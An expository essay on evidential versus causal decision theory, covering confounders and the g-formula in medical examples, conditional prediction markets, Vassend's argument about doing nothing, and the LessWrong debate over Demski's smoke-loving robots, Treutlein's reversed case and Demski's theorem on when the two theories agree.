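A confounder is a common cause of a treatment and its outcome. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors gave a drug to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the others.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 died | 12 of 20 died |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 died | 8 of 80 died |
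| All patients | 41 of 100 died | 20 of 100 died |

Patients who took the drug died twice as often as patients who didn't. But the death rate was lower with the drug in both groups: 50% instead of 60% among the severely ill, and 5% instead of 10% among the mildly ill. The people who took it died more often because they were sicker to begin with. A statistician corrects for this by averaging the two groups' death rates, weighting each group by its share of all the patients. The result is 27.5% with the drug and 35% without it. This is the same calculation as cutting the link, with severity in place of the hidden input.

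Adjusting for a common effect can introduce bias. Suppose a coin toss decides which half of another 200 patients get a drug that has no effect on survival. Half of the patients in each group are frail, and 60% of frail patients die, compared with 10% of the rest, so 35 out of 100 die in each group. The drug makes everyone who takes it tired, and frail patients are tired anyway. A researcher who looks only at tired patients will find that 35 of 100 died with the drug and 30 of 50 died without it. The drug seems to cut the death rate from 60% to 35%, because all the tired patients without the drug are frail, compared with only half of those with it. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a section on variables of this kind, which "induce or amplify bias".

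### The HIV treatment example

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, used a harder medical case to argue about EDT. It concerns HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV, and a study with four stages:

1. A coin toss decides whether each patient gets a first course of HAART.
2. Some time later, doctors check each patient for a symptom. Early HAART makes the symptom less common and poor underlying health makes it more common, but nobody measures underlying health directly.
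3. The doctors use the symptom to decide who gets a second course.
4. Some of the patients die. Underlying health and both courses of HAART affect who does.

A new patient arrives from the same population, and nobody knows anything else about her. Should she get the first course, the second, both or neither?

This calculation has to include the symptom, because the doctors gave the second course mostly to patients who were already doing badly. But the first course and underlying health both affect the symptom, so the usual adjustment will distort the comparison between patients who had the first course and those who didn't. *Causal Inference* calls this pattern treatment-confounder feedback.

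Some invented numbers show how much it matters. Say that half of the patients are frail and half are robust. Without HAART, 90% of frail patients and 30% of robust ones die, and each course lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Without the first course, every frail patient and half of the robust ones develop the symptom. With it, half of the frail patients do and none of the robust ones. The doctors give the second course to 80% of patients with the symptom and 20% of patients without it. There are then three ways to get a death rate for each plan from the study's records:

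| Plan | Unadjusted | Adjusted, same symptom rate for all | Adjusted, symptom rate depends on first course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both courses | 53% | 50% | 40% |
| First only | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| Second only | 57% | 40% | 50% |
| Neither | 47% | 50% | 60% |

The unadjusted figures are the death rates among patients who received each plan, and they favor giving only the first course. The middle column adjusts for the symptom as if it were an ordinary confounder, using a symptom rate of 50% whether or not the patient had early HAART. It favors giving only the second course. Early HAART looks harmful there because a patient who has the symptom despite it is certainly frail, while a patient who has the symptom without it might be robust. The last column is correct because it uses the symptom rate that results from each first choice, which is 25% with early HAART and 75% without. The epidemiologist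 James Robins proposed this method, called the g-formula, in 1986.

### The charge against EDT

All three columns come from the same records, so an agent needs a reason to prefer the last one. The critics on LessWrong argued that EDT can't supply one. If an agent reads Jeffrey's rule as an instruction to compare the death rates of patients who received each plan, it will use the unadjusted figures and leave out the second course, which would have saved one patient in ten. To do better, it has to know that the symptom comes after the first course and guides the second. In the critics' view, an agent that relies on such knowledge is following CDT, even if it claims to follow EDT. They have raised the same objection to the claim that EDT agrees with CDT once an agent conditions on all of its inputs.

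The records are not enough by themselves. Suppose that the doctors had assigned the drug to the 200 patients in the earlier table by tossing a coin, and had recorded how ill each patient was a month later. Every number could be the same, but the drug would now be the reason that 80% of the people who took it were severely ill, compared with 20% of the others. The correct comparison would then be 41% against 20%, and nobody should take the drug. An agent that sees only the numbers can't tell which of the two stories is true.

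### The reply: my act, given what I know

Defenders of EDT replied that the critics had the agent condition on the wrong event. The agent is considering whether to give this patient HAART, given what it has observed about her. The unadjusted figures apply instead to a patient picked at random from those the study's doctors treated. On this view, the critics had chosen a bad reference class, the group from which one takes a frequency.

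One forum example was about throwing away expensive things. People who do this tend to be rich, but it would be silly to throw away a watch to learn that one is rich. The correlation comes from people who throw things away because they can afford to, and someone who does it to get evidence of wealth isn't a random member of that group. In the same discussion, a defender of EDT asked what would happen in the smoking lesion case if everyone followed EDT and nobody knew whether they had the lesion. If EDT tells them all to abstain, nobody smokes, and the correlation that was supposed to justify abstaining disappears. The statistics must therefore come from people who choose in some other way. This is a good reason not to assume that the statistics apply to an evidential agent, though it doesn't prove that the agent's own act is no evidence of a lesion.

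The reply works well for the HIV patient. The agent knows whether she has the symptom before deciding on the second course. Her underlying health can affect the agent's choice only through the symptom, so once the agent knows whether she has it, the choice gives no further evidence about her health. The second course lowers her risk by ten points whether or not she has the symptom, so the agent gives it.

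When the agent decides about the first course, it has seen nothing that depends on the patient's health, so this choice isn't evidence about her health either. It can also predict that it will give the second course later. Her risk of death is then 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% with the first course and 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% without it, where the first term in each sum is for the case with the symptom and the second for the case without. The agent therefore gives both courses, in agreement with the g-formula.

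The agent never compares first courses after seeing the symptom, so the problem with common effects doesn't arise here. At the second decision, the agent may well infer that a patient who has the symptom despite early HAART is frail. This inference is correct, and it can't mislead the agent in choosing the first course, which is already over.

Critics answered that this was just CDT again. But the same procedure still recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends both.

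The critics seem right that the agent can't get its probabilities from the records alone. It also needs beliefs about how the doctors chose and how its own choice will differ from theirs, and causal diagrams are the best available tool for working this out. But EDT allows an agent to have beliefs about causes. An agent that is unsure how the records arose can give each possible causal diagram a probability and average over them, as it would with any other uncertainty, before it applies Jeffrey's rule.

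### When hidden health affects the chooser

The reply depends on the assumption that the patient's health affects the agent's choice only through what the agent has observed. Suppose instead that an experienced doctor makes the second decision, and that she reacts to something about frail patients that she can't identify, such as their color or tone of voice. Her patient had the first course and doesn't have the symptom, and one in three such patients is frail. If she treats 80% of the frail ones and 40% of the robust ones, her decision to treat this patient raises the probability of frailty to one in two, and a decision not to treat lowers it to one in seven.

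According to Jeffrey's rule, the patient's risk of death is then 40% if the doctor treats her and about 29% if she doesn't. So the doctor withholds the second course, although it would have lowered the patient's risk from 40% to 30%. The doctor can't avoid this by considering only her own act and not those of the study's doctors, because her own act is the evidence. Her patient's health is a hidden influence on her choice, as the lesion is on the smoker's. If the doctor could work out what she was reacting to, she would be like the agent who notices a tickle, and she would treat the patient.

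The two sides on LessWrong disagreed about how often this happens, for example in the case of a woman who wakes up at a random time in a dark room without a clock. In the past, the later it was, the more likely she was to get up. She gets into trouble at work only if she arrives after her boss, whose alarm goes off at seven. If her getting up is evidence that it is late, then staying in bed is good news, because it suggests that it is early and her boss is probably still asleep. A defender of EDT thought that her getting up could not be such evidence, since she can't base her decision on a time she doesn't know. His critic stipulated that the correlation exists even without a clock.

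Something must produce the correlation, however, and the most obvious candidate is that she feels more rested later in the morning. If she notices this feeling, it works as a tickle, and she has no reason to stay in bed. If it affects her without her noticing, EDT can advise her to stay in bed. The defender's reply therefore works for most everyday choices, in which people act on things they are aware of, but it can fail when an influence is hidden.

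### Prediction markets

The difference between one's own act and other people's also matters when using a prediction market to make decisions. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will happen if some condition is met, and get their money back if it isn't. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on whether emissions will rise over the next ten years if a treaty becomes law. If the odds settle at nine to one, the traders put the probability of a rise at about 90%, given the treaty. A second market gives the probability without the treaty. If the first probability is higher, it doesn't follow that the traders expect the treaty to increase emissions.

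*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives an example in which Crocs have a 10% chance of becoming fashionable if President Biden passes something called the DRESS-WELL Act, and a 5% chance if he doesn't. The act may have no effect on footwear. Perhaps he will pass it only if early sales of Crocs are strong, in which case passing it is just a sign of strong sales. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same objection to futarchy, the proposal to make decisions by consulting conditional prediction markets. A company's board might ask traders to predict its share price if it fires the chief executive and if it keeps him, and then choose the option with the higher price. But the board could have reasons for firing him that the traders don't know, and the prices would reflect the traders' guesses about those reasons.

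Suppose governments have a private emissions forecast that is bad half the time and good half the time. When the forecast is bad, the probability that emissions rise is 95% without the treaty and 85% with it. When it is good, the probabilities are 30% and 20%. Governments sign the treaty 80% of the time when the forecast is bad and 20% of the time when it is good. Well-informed traders who can't see the forecast will put the probability of a rise at 72% with the treaty and 43% without it, even though the treaty reduces the probability by ten points whether the forecast is good or bad.

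Under EDT, a voter who sees these prices should still support the treaty if her support makes it slightly more likely and doesn't change the forecast. The traders conditioned on what governments decide, whereas she is deciding what to support. She hasn't seen the forecast, so her support is no evidence that it is bad, and it makes a rise in emissions slightly less likely. A minister who has seen the forecast should also want to sign, because under EDT he conditions on the forecast, and the treaty helps whether the forecast is good or bad.

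So these examples are a good objection to acting on the market price, but a weaker objection to EDT. The price would be a better guide if the traders knew everything relevant that the governments knew when they decided. This is the condition that the HIV patient's doctor had to meet, applied to a whole government. The condition fails if officials act on hunches that never appear in a forecast.

### Vassend's argument about doing nothing

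In each of these cases, evidential reasoning goes wrong because a confounder affects both the act and the outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT also has a problem where there is no confounder. He regards the tickle defense and Jeffrey's ratifiability as ways to imitate CDT by conditioning on confounders, and looks for a case without any.

His example is a computer that works most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should obviously leave it alone, and she doesn't need exact probabilities to see this. She can infer it from two claims:

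1. Leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works.
2. Trying to fix it will lower that probability.

Vassend makes this more precise with the example of a machine that works whenever two of its parts are in the same state. The first part is in either of two states with about equal probability, and the second matches it, say, 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. If someone forces the second part into either state, it no longer follows the first, and the machine works only about half the time. For a causal theorist who uses Pearl's diagrams, leaving the machine alone means leaving every arrow in place, so the probability that it works stays at 90% and both claims are true.

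In EDT, the natural version of the first claim is P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and that of the second is P(works | interfere) < P(works). But P(works) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the owner is to choose each act. If she is 80% likely to leave the machine alone, P(works) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone then raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, which contradicts the first claim. Conditioning on further variables doesn't help, because the same averaging applies whatever else she holds fixed.

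Vassend's proof doesn't assume that the owner has probabilities for her own acts, only that some set of probabilities for them would fit her other beliefs. But it misses the case in which the only such set makes her certain to leave the machine alone. In that case, P(works) is 0.9 and both claims are true, provided that she can still condition on an act with probability zero, which Vassend allows. This exception will help few evidential theorists, since an agent who is still deliberating is rarely certain what she will do.

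A better reply, which Vassend considers, is to give up the first claim. The owner can accept that leaving the computer alone makes it more likely to work than she thought before choosing, and leaving it alone will still be the right choice under EDT. Vassend thinks this has a drawback. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, she would naturally put the probability of a week without trouble at two thirds. Under EDT, her overall probability also depends on how likely she is to start tinkering, so she can't just match it to the computer's record. Vassend finds it strange that she should need a view about her own acts before she can have one about the computer.

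It seems less strange if the record covers only weeks in which nobody tried to fix the computer, as it presumably does. Two thirds is then the probability that the computer will get through the week *if she leaves it alone*. An evidential agent can use the figure for that conditional probability, and otherwise needs only to believe that tinkering would make things worse. If there is a real chance that she will tinker, a causal theorist should also be less than two thirds confident that the computer will get through the week.

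Vassend is right that an evidential agent can't use "doing nothing makes no difference" to mean that doing nothing leaves her overall probability unchanged. She could express the idea by keeping a second set of probabilities for the computer considered apart from anything she might do to it. Vassend replies that only causal thinking would give her a reason to keep two sets. He adds that if evidential theorists may justify their probabilities however they like, they could simply declare that P(cancer | smoking) equals P(cancer | do(smoking)), and they would no longer disagree with CDT.

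But evidential theorists can allow causal reasoning without allowing that. A smoker who believes a hidden lesion is influencing her present choice can't honestly set the two probabilities equal, because her causal beliefs imply that her choice is evidence of the lesion.

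## Robots that do not know their own preferences

An agent that follows EDT may find it hard to believe that a lesion is influencing its choice. Participants in the LessWrong debate pointed out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. Abram Demski called the problem ill-posed for this reason in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). Demski tried to build a "steelman", the strongest version of someone else's argument, using robots that follow EDT and still have a hidden input.

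### The charge that the smoking lesion is ill-posed

Suppose everyone follows EDT and knows the statistics for the whole population. A few people accidentally do the opposite of what they chose, and these accidents are equally common with and without the lesion.

1. If smoking were strong evidence of the lesion, everyone would choose to abstain.
2. The only smokers would then be people who smoked by accident, and they would have the lesion no more often than anyone else.
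3. Smoking would therefore be no evidence of the lesion, and EDT would recommend it to everyone.
4. Once everyone chose to smoke, smoking would still be no evidence of the lesion, so nobody would have a reason to stop.

This population ends up smoking, as CDT recommends.

A causal theorist can answer that a decision theory should give good advice to anyone with the beliefs in the story, including an evidential agent who wrongly thinks that the statistics apply to her. But if she chooses badly, the fault may lie in her beliefs and not in EDT. A better answer is that some hidden causes don't work through the choice. In van Fraassen's prisoner's dilemma, a shared disturbance makes both prisoners slip after they have chosen, so their slips are linked even if both follow EDT. Demski's objection applies to stories in which people with and without the lesion have the same preferences and follow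 the same theory, because then nothing makes them choose differently. He repaired the case by giving his robots different preferences and hiding the difference from them.

### Cutting the links that knowledge would screen off

Demski wrote for LessWrong readers, who mostly count Newcomb's problem against CDT because one-boxers end up richer. The smoking lesion had become a more popular argument for CDT among them, since abstaining makes nobody better off. To see whether there was a sound idea behind this argument, Demski tested one he thought he had read in an academic paper he could no longer find. According to this idea, EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on all the inputs to its decision. Real agents often can't, so EDT goes wrong. CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that the inputs would screen off if the agent knew them.

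On this view, CDT gives an ignorant agent the advice that EDT would give a well-informed one. Demski thinks CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem, so he saw from the start that cutting links might lead to better decisions in some cases and worse ones in others. For the sake of argument, he assumed that a better causal diagram could solve Newcomb's problem, and looked for a case where cutting links clearly helped.

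Instead of choosing a single act, an agent can choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make. Demski calls this choice updateless when the agent uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything. He suspected that updateless EDT could handle every case that seems to need causal reasoning, so he needed an example in which updateless EDT fails too.

### Two types of robot

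Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which get 10 units of utility from smoking. The other half lose 1 unit if they smoke, because it costs something to obtain a cigarette. Every robot assigns a utility of −100 to its own destruction.

A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot listed, whether or not that robot smokes. The robots know about the hunter but can't see the list, so they can't tell from their own serial numbers whether they are smoke-lovers.

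| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots act on their preferences without knowing which type they are. Demski makes this possible by dividing each robot into two modules. The *epistemic module* holds the robot's beliefs about the world and has no access to its utilities. The *decision module* combines the epistemic module's probabilities with the robot's utilities and picks the act with the highest expected utility. The epistemic module can't observe this calculation and can learn about the robot's preferences only from what the robot does, so it has no tickle to detect.

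The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that an agent without full information about its beliefs and utilities could not apply the theory's rules. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a discussion of Ahmed's work, Schwarz replies that an agent that doesn't know its utilities may not be able to *know* the expected utility of its options, but decision theory doesn't require it to know this. The robots illustrate his point, because their decision modules calculate correctly without any part of the robot believing that it loves smoking.

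Demski admits this is a bad way to design an agent. He defends it as a toy example, as a plausible extrapolation from the AI systems of the time, and as a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

### How often the smoke-lovers smoke

Conditional probabilities are undefined for an act that never happens, so each robot *explores* by trying either act with a small probability, ε, regardless of its calculations. The robots that don't love smoking smoke only when they explore. The smoke-lovers' choice is harder to work out, because the evidence that smoking provides depends on how often they smoke.

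If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, they would make up half of the smokers and half of the abstainers. To a smoke-lover, smoking would then be worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining would be worth −50, so it would choose to smoke. But if every smoke-lover chose to smoke, nearly all smokers would be smoke-lovers and hardly any abstainers would be. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so a smoke-lover would choose to abstain. The stable rate of smoking among smoke-lovers lies in between, where the two acts have the same value.

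One of Demski's readers worked out this rate. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers among all the robots, and suppose that they smoke k times as often as the exploration rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(smoke-lover | smoke) = kn / (kn + 1 − n)

Almost all robots abstain, so P(smoke-lover | abstain) is about n. Smoking adds 10 and destruction subtracts 100, so a smoke-lover is indifferent when smoking raises its probability of destruction by exactly 0.1:

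kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

The solution is k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²), which is 1.5 when n = 1/2. With 5,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1%, about 75 smoke-lovers and 50 other robots smoke. Smoke-lovers are then 60% of the smokers and about 50% of the abstainers, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at about −50. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations would keep them at this rate.

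The formula for k fails if more than 90% of the robots are smoke-lovers, because smoking can't raise a probability above 90% by another ten points. Smoke-lovers then smoke with a probability of 10 − 9/n, which is no longer close to zero. For example, if 95 of every 100 robots love smoking, 50 of those 95 smoke, and the other 45 abstain, as do the five robots that don't love smoking. A robot that smokes is certain to be a smoke-lover, and one that abstains has a 90% chance of being one, so both acts are worth −90. The reader confirmed both formulas with a short simulation.

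A smoke-lover that follows CDT doesn't treat its act as evidence about its type. When the two types are equally common, it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys it anyway, leaving it with −90. A smoke-lover that follows EDT nearly always abstains, which leaves it with −100. Causal agents therefore do better here, although evidential agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

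Updateless EDT doesn't help, according to Demski, because the robots are already as ignorant of their type as they could usefully be. A reader suggested that both types might agree to turn themselves into CDT agents that look up their utilities as needed. Demski answered, and the reader accepted, that the robots that don't love smoking would refuse. They don't know their type, so they would expect their CDT successors to smoke sometimes, which their own decision modules score as a loss. They would rather write a dislike of smoking into their successors, but doing so would reveal which type they were.

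### A hidden input without a bad design?

Another reader tried to find a case that didn't need such a strange design. An agent is considering a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and puts the probability of success at 50%. It can first run a calculation that reduces its payoff by 10 and changes this probability to either 1% or 99%. It will then go only if the probability is 99%. Running the calculation first is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, while going without it is worth −450.

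The reader thought that an EDT agent couldn't settle on always running the calculation. If it always did, going on the mission would be evidence that the answer had been 99%, so going on the mission without the calculation would seem to be worth 89. He expected the agent to usually run the calculation but sometimes go without it. Demski replied that EDT wouldn't recommend going without it, just as it wouldn't recommend wagging a dog's tail to make the dog happy. A wagging tail is evidence of a happy dog, but not if you are the one wagging it. Likewise, the agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't yet run the calculation, so going without it is no evidence of a good answer.

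The reader agreed, and concluded that his example was still useful for showing how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different choices. That conclusion seems too strong for people, who often act on influences they can't detect, like the doctor who reacts to something in her frail patients. But it is fair for agents that can inspect their own states just before they choose.

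### The reversed case

Johannes Treutlein kept Demski's robots but changed their payoffs. The hunter still destroys only the smoke-lovers, but the robots no longer care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking, but it then gets sick and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. Any other robot that smokes always loses 100. Not smoking is worth 0 to every robot.

A smoke-lover that follows EDT can reason that the other robots would never have a reason to smoke, whatever probabilities they assigned. A robot that chooses to smoke must therefore be a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it before it gets sick. Smoking is then worth about +10, so the smoke-lover smokes, and things turn out as it expected.

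A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself only a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. It passes up 10 units because it ignores the evidence its own choice provides. CDT fails here in the same way EDT failed in Demski's version.

EDT's success depends on how the robots behave to begin with. With exploration, some of the robots that smoke do so by accident, and smoking has a positive value only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. This requires smoke-lovers to already be smoking at more than nine times the exploration rate. In a population where smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring, an EDT robot values smoking at −40 and abstains, just as a CDT robot does. Treutlein's reasoning works for robots that know their choice isn't due to exploration.

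One reader defended CDT with a story that has the same payoffs for a good person. People in the story don't know whether they are good or evil. Wielding a magic sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, which are worth 10 to her, but makes an evil person itch for life, which is worth -100 to her. If half the people are evil, a good person who can't tell which she is should surely leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. The reader granted that a real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and infer that she is good, but this would be information that the problem leaves out.

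It is hard to say whom the sword in the story would hurt, because an evil person gets nothing from heroic deeds and so never has a reason to pick it up. If everyone reasoned as Treutlein's EDT robots do, good people would take the sword, evil people would leave it, and nobody would itch except by accident. A good person who holds back is protecting herself from a mistake that only evil people could make and that they have no reason to make.

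Demski called Treutlein's case an excellent example, and tried to find a rule that would get both versions right. For each act, his rule first updates on having chosen the act, and then asks how much better it is than the alternative with the robot's probable type held fixed:

Gain(x) = E[U | x] − E[U | x, do(the other act)]

In Demski's version, smoking gains 10 and abstaining gains −10, so a smoke-lover smokes. Treutlein showed that the rule fails in his own version, where smoking still gains at most 10 but abstaining gains 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain). That is at least 40 when the types are equally common, so the rule recommends abstaining. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

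### One robot's probabilities, another robot's utilities

In Treutlein's diagnosis, a smoke-lover evaluating smoking considers the possibility that it is the other type of robot, but the utility it assigns to that possibility comes from its actual decision module, which belongs to a smoke-lover. It therefore judges the outcomes it would face if it didn't love smoking by how much a smoke-lover would enjoy them. In Treutlein's words, the robots "fail to condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge".

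A consistent robot would use the smoke-lovers' utilities for the case where it is a smoke-lover and the other robots' utilities for the case where it isn't. Every robot would then make the same calculation and the same decision, so a robot's choice would not be evidence of its type, and EDT and CDT would agree. With equal numbers of each type, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 under Demski's payoffs, and abstaining is worth −50. Under Treutlein's, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining is worth 0.

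| How a smoke-lover calculates | Demski's payoffs: smoke / abstain | Treutlein's payoffs: smoke / abstain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, with its own utilities | −50 / −50 | about +10 / 0 |
| CDT, with its own utilities | −40 / −50 | −40 / 0 |
| Either theory, with each type's utilities | −45.5 / −50 | −45 / 0 |
| Knowing that it is a smoke-lover | −90 / −100 | +10 / 0 |

A drawback of the consistent calculation is that, with Demski's payoffs, even the robots that dislike smoking would smoke. Their decision modules contain the information that would prevent this, but the calculation does not use it.

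The table also counts against the hypothesis that Demski set out to test, that cutting the link gives an ignorant agent the advice it would get from EDT with full information. If that were true, the second and last rows would always favor the same act. They do with Demski's payoffs, because a smoke-lover's utilities make smoking ten points better whether or not the hunter is coming, so any weights favor smoking as long as they are the same for both acts. With Treutlein's payoffs, the better act depends on the hidden input. Full information would put all the weight on the robot's true type, but cutting the link leaves the weights at 50% each, because it removes the evidence that the act provides without telling the robot its type.

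Demski came to a similar conclusion in *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017). He wrote that CDT does better in some cases where agents lack self-knowledge and EDT does better in others, so one can't defend CDT as a general remedy for the problem.

### Demski's theorem

If neither theory handles self-ignorance well, one might require rational agents to have more self-knowledge. Demski proved later in 2017 that a small amount is enough to make EDT and CDT agree. The agent doesn't need to know its preferences or what shaped them. It needs to know only its *mixed strategy*, which is the probability with which it will perform each act. The theorem has four assumptions:

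1. **Exploration.** The agent gives every act at least a small probability ε.
2. **Maximization.** It gives more than ε only to acts that have the highest expected utility according to its own theory, EDT or CDT.
3. **Ratifiability.** When it calculates these expected utilities, it already knows which mixed strategy it will choose.
4. **Implementability.** The mixed strategy is the only direct influence on the act. In a causal diagram, it is the act's only parent.

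Under these assumptions, exactly the same mixed strategies are possible for an EDT agent and a CDT agent.

To see why, let d be the mixed strategy, x an act, and h a possible value of all the other inputs to the decision. By Bayes' rule, the weight that EDT gives to h when the agent considers x is

P(h | x, d) = P(h | d) × P(x | h, d) / P(x | d)

Exploration guarantees that P(x | d) isn't zero. By implementability, the other inputs can affect the act only through the mixed strategy, so once d is known, h doesn't change the probability of x. P(x | h, d) therefore equals P(x | d), the fraction is 1, and EDT's weight is P(h | d), the same as CDT's. Both theories also assign x the same value for each h, so they give every act the same expected utility. A mixed strategy that satisfies the second assumption for one theory therefore satisfies it for the other.

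As Demski says, the proof is a version of the tickle defense, with the mixed strategy as the tickle. It has the same weak point as Jeffrey's proposal, because the agent never compares mixed strategies by how welcome the news of each would be. If it did, the two theories could disagree again.

Demski's robots violate the third assumption. A smoke-lover that knew it would smoke 1.5 times as often as the exploration rate would also know its type, because the other robots never exceed that rate. It would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100, so it would smoke under either theory. With Treutlein's payoffs, two outcomes are consistent with self-knowledge under both EDT and CDT. If a smoke-lover knows it will smoke, it can infer its type, expects +10 from smoking, and smokes. If it knows it will smoke only when exploring, it learns nothing about its type, expects −40 from smoking, and abstains.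 The theorem gives no reason to prefer the better outcome.

In Newcomb's problem, the theorem favors two-boxing if the predictor can forecast the agent's mixed strategy but not how the random part will turn out. Demski accepted this result even though he believed two-boxers do badly. He thought no way of evaluating single acts would solve such problems, and that they called for updateless choice or some other method.

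### Demski's later doubts

Implementability is a strong assumption. It rules out a lesion that acts after the decision, a predictor that can foresee the agent's random choices, and the disturbance that makes van Fraassen's prisoners slip together. Demski at first thought such cases were unfair, because an agent learns what its acts cause by varying them independently of everything else, and something in the environment prevents this. He became less confident after thinking about XOR blackmail, in which a perfect predictor sends a threatening letter only under conditions that depend on the agent's response. The assumption fails there too, but the problem doesn't seem unfair.

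Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, called implementability the hardest of his assumptions to accept and looked for another argument for the same conclusion. He imagined a coin-matching game in which the opponent sees the agent's move before playing, so the agent always gets 0. A CDT agent may still believe that the other move would have won. Because it can never tell in advance which move that will be, it comes to expect one half from each. If offered a quarter to sit the game out, it would refuse and keep losing. An EDT agent expects 0 from either move and would take the quarter. Demski's principle is that an agent shouldn't hold expectations about its acts that experience could systematically correct. For acts that the agent continues to perform, this gives a CDT agent a reason to adopt the same expectations as an EDT agent.

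The principle is much weaker for acts that the agent never performs, because experience can't correct expectations about them. Demski called this "a major caveat", since the two theories could assign the same value to everything an agent does and still lead it to act differently. Exploration gives the agent some experience of every act, but that experience may be misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Demski's post about XOR blackmail that people may forgive a betrayal that came from random exploration and punish one that the agent decided on. An agent that learned from its random betrayals would then expect forgiveness for deliberate ones too. Demski agreed.

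In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Abram Demski traced his remaining doubts to two features of his arguments. First, they all required every act to have a nonzero probability, but a perfect predictor can set up a situation that is possible only if the agent acts in a certain way. Second, they relied on causal diagrams in which an agent is certain that whatever it observes is true. Such an agent can't wonder whether it is inside a predictor's simulation and seeing something false. Demski proposed a framework that allows for this doubt. He later added a note that he no longer endorsed the post's direction, though he still endorsed most of its specific observations.

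### Can a verdict count against a decision theory?

Demski introduced his robots as a problem that CDT solves correctly and EDT doesn't. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, cites this as an example of a common mistake. Decision theorists often start with a strong intuition about what to do in some case, then credit a theory for agreeing with it. DiGiovanni compares them to someone who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems intuitively right, and concludes from this that he will probably win.

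DiGiovanni argues that a verdict such as "the robot should smoke" is just a claim that there are decisive reasons for smoking, and can't add any support beyond those reasons. An intuition about a case can help us find reasons, but we should then ask whether they are convincing in their own right. In the smoking lesion, he thinks the reason to smoke is that a decision shouldn't be about managing the news. He also feels strongly that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma, because the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same. But this looks like managing the news too. Matching a theory to both verdicts won't settle the conflict, and he is willing to accept news management if the independent arguments for EDT are good enough.

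One objection is that a strong intuition may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that we should trust an intuition on these grounds only if we have had feedback on similar ones. We have plenty of practice at finding reasons that are easy to state, but very little at confirming those that take years to articulate. He says he would change his mind if someone could show that such intuitions have a good track record.

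The discussion of the robots supports him on this point. Treutlein's smoker and the owner of the magic sword face the same payoffs, yet it seems natural that the smoker should smoke and the swordsman hold back. At least one of these intuitions must come from the story rather than the structure of the problem. By contrast, Treutlein's complaint about mismatched probabilities and utilities is a reason in DiGiovanni's sense, because one can accept it without any opinion on whether the robots should smoke.

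A very specific reason is harder to separate from the verdict it supports. "Smoking won't put this robot on the hunter's list" explains why the robot should smoke, but anyone who rejects that verdict will deny that this is enough to justify smoking. An evidential theorist can reply, as she did about the original lesion, that the robot doesn't know whether it is on the list and that choosing to smoke is evidence that it is. The robots show that an EDT agent can be in this position, which the original story failed to show. Whether the agent should then abstain depends on whether the evidential theorist's reply is sound.

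## Christiano's argument and his correction of it

The evidential theorist replied that a robot doesn't know whether it is on the hunter's list. The researcher Paul Christiano once proposed that such ignorance shouldn't matter. In a LessWrong post about what causality means to an evidential decision theorist, he argued that EDT tells an agent to condition on every input to its decision, and that the agent can get the same result by ignoring everything upstream of the decision. He later commented that part of this was "wrong or at least badly incomplete", because an agent can't condition on inputs it has no access to.

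### The argument for dropping the inputs

Christiano was answering a common complaint that EDT can't be right because it has no role for causation, and the difference between correlation and causation matters in practice. He replied that a causal diagram implies a set of statistical relationships, such as which variables screen off which others. For an evidential theorist, these relationships are all that matters about causation to a decision.

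Let X be the decision, Y the thing the agent cares about, and Z all the inputs to X. Suppose that the agent's beliefs fit a causal diagram containing all of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. EDT tells the agent to choose the X with the best expected Y, conditional on Z. Limited introspection may make this difficult, but it is what the agent would like to do.
2. Given Z, the decision is evidence only about its own effects.
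3. Conditioning on X therefore gives the same expectations as intervening with do(X).
4. The agent would get the same recommendation from a smaller diagram that left out everything upstream of X.
5. An EDT agent will want to use this shortcut, and it will then choose as CDT does.

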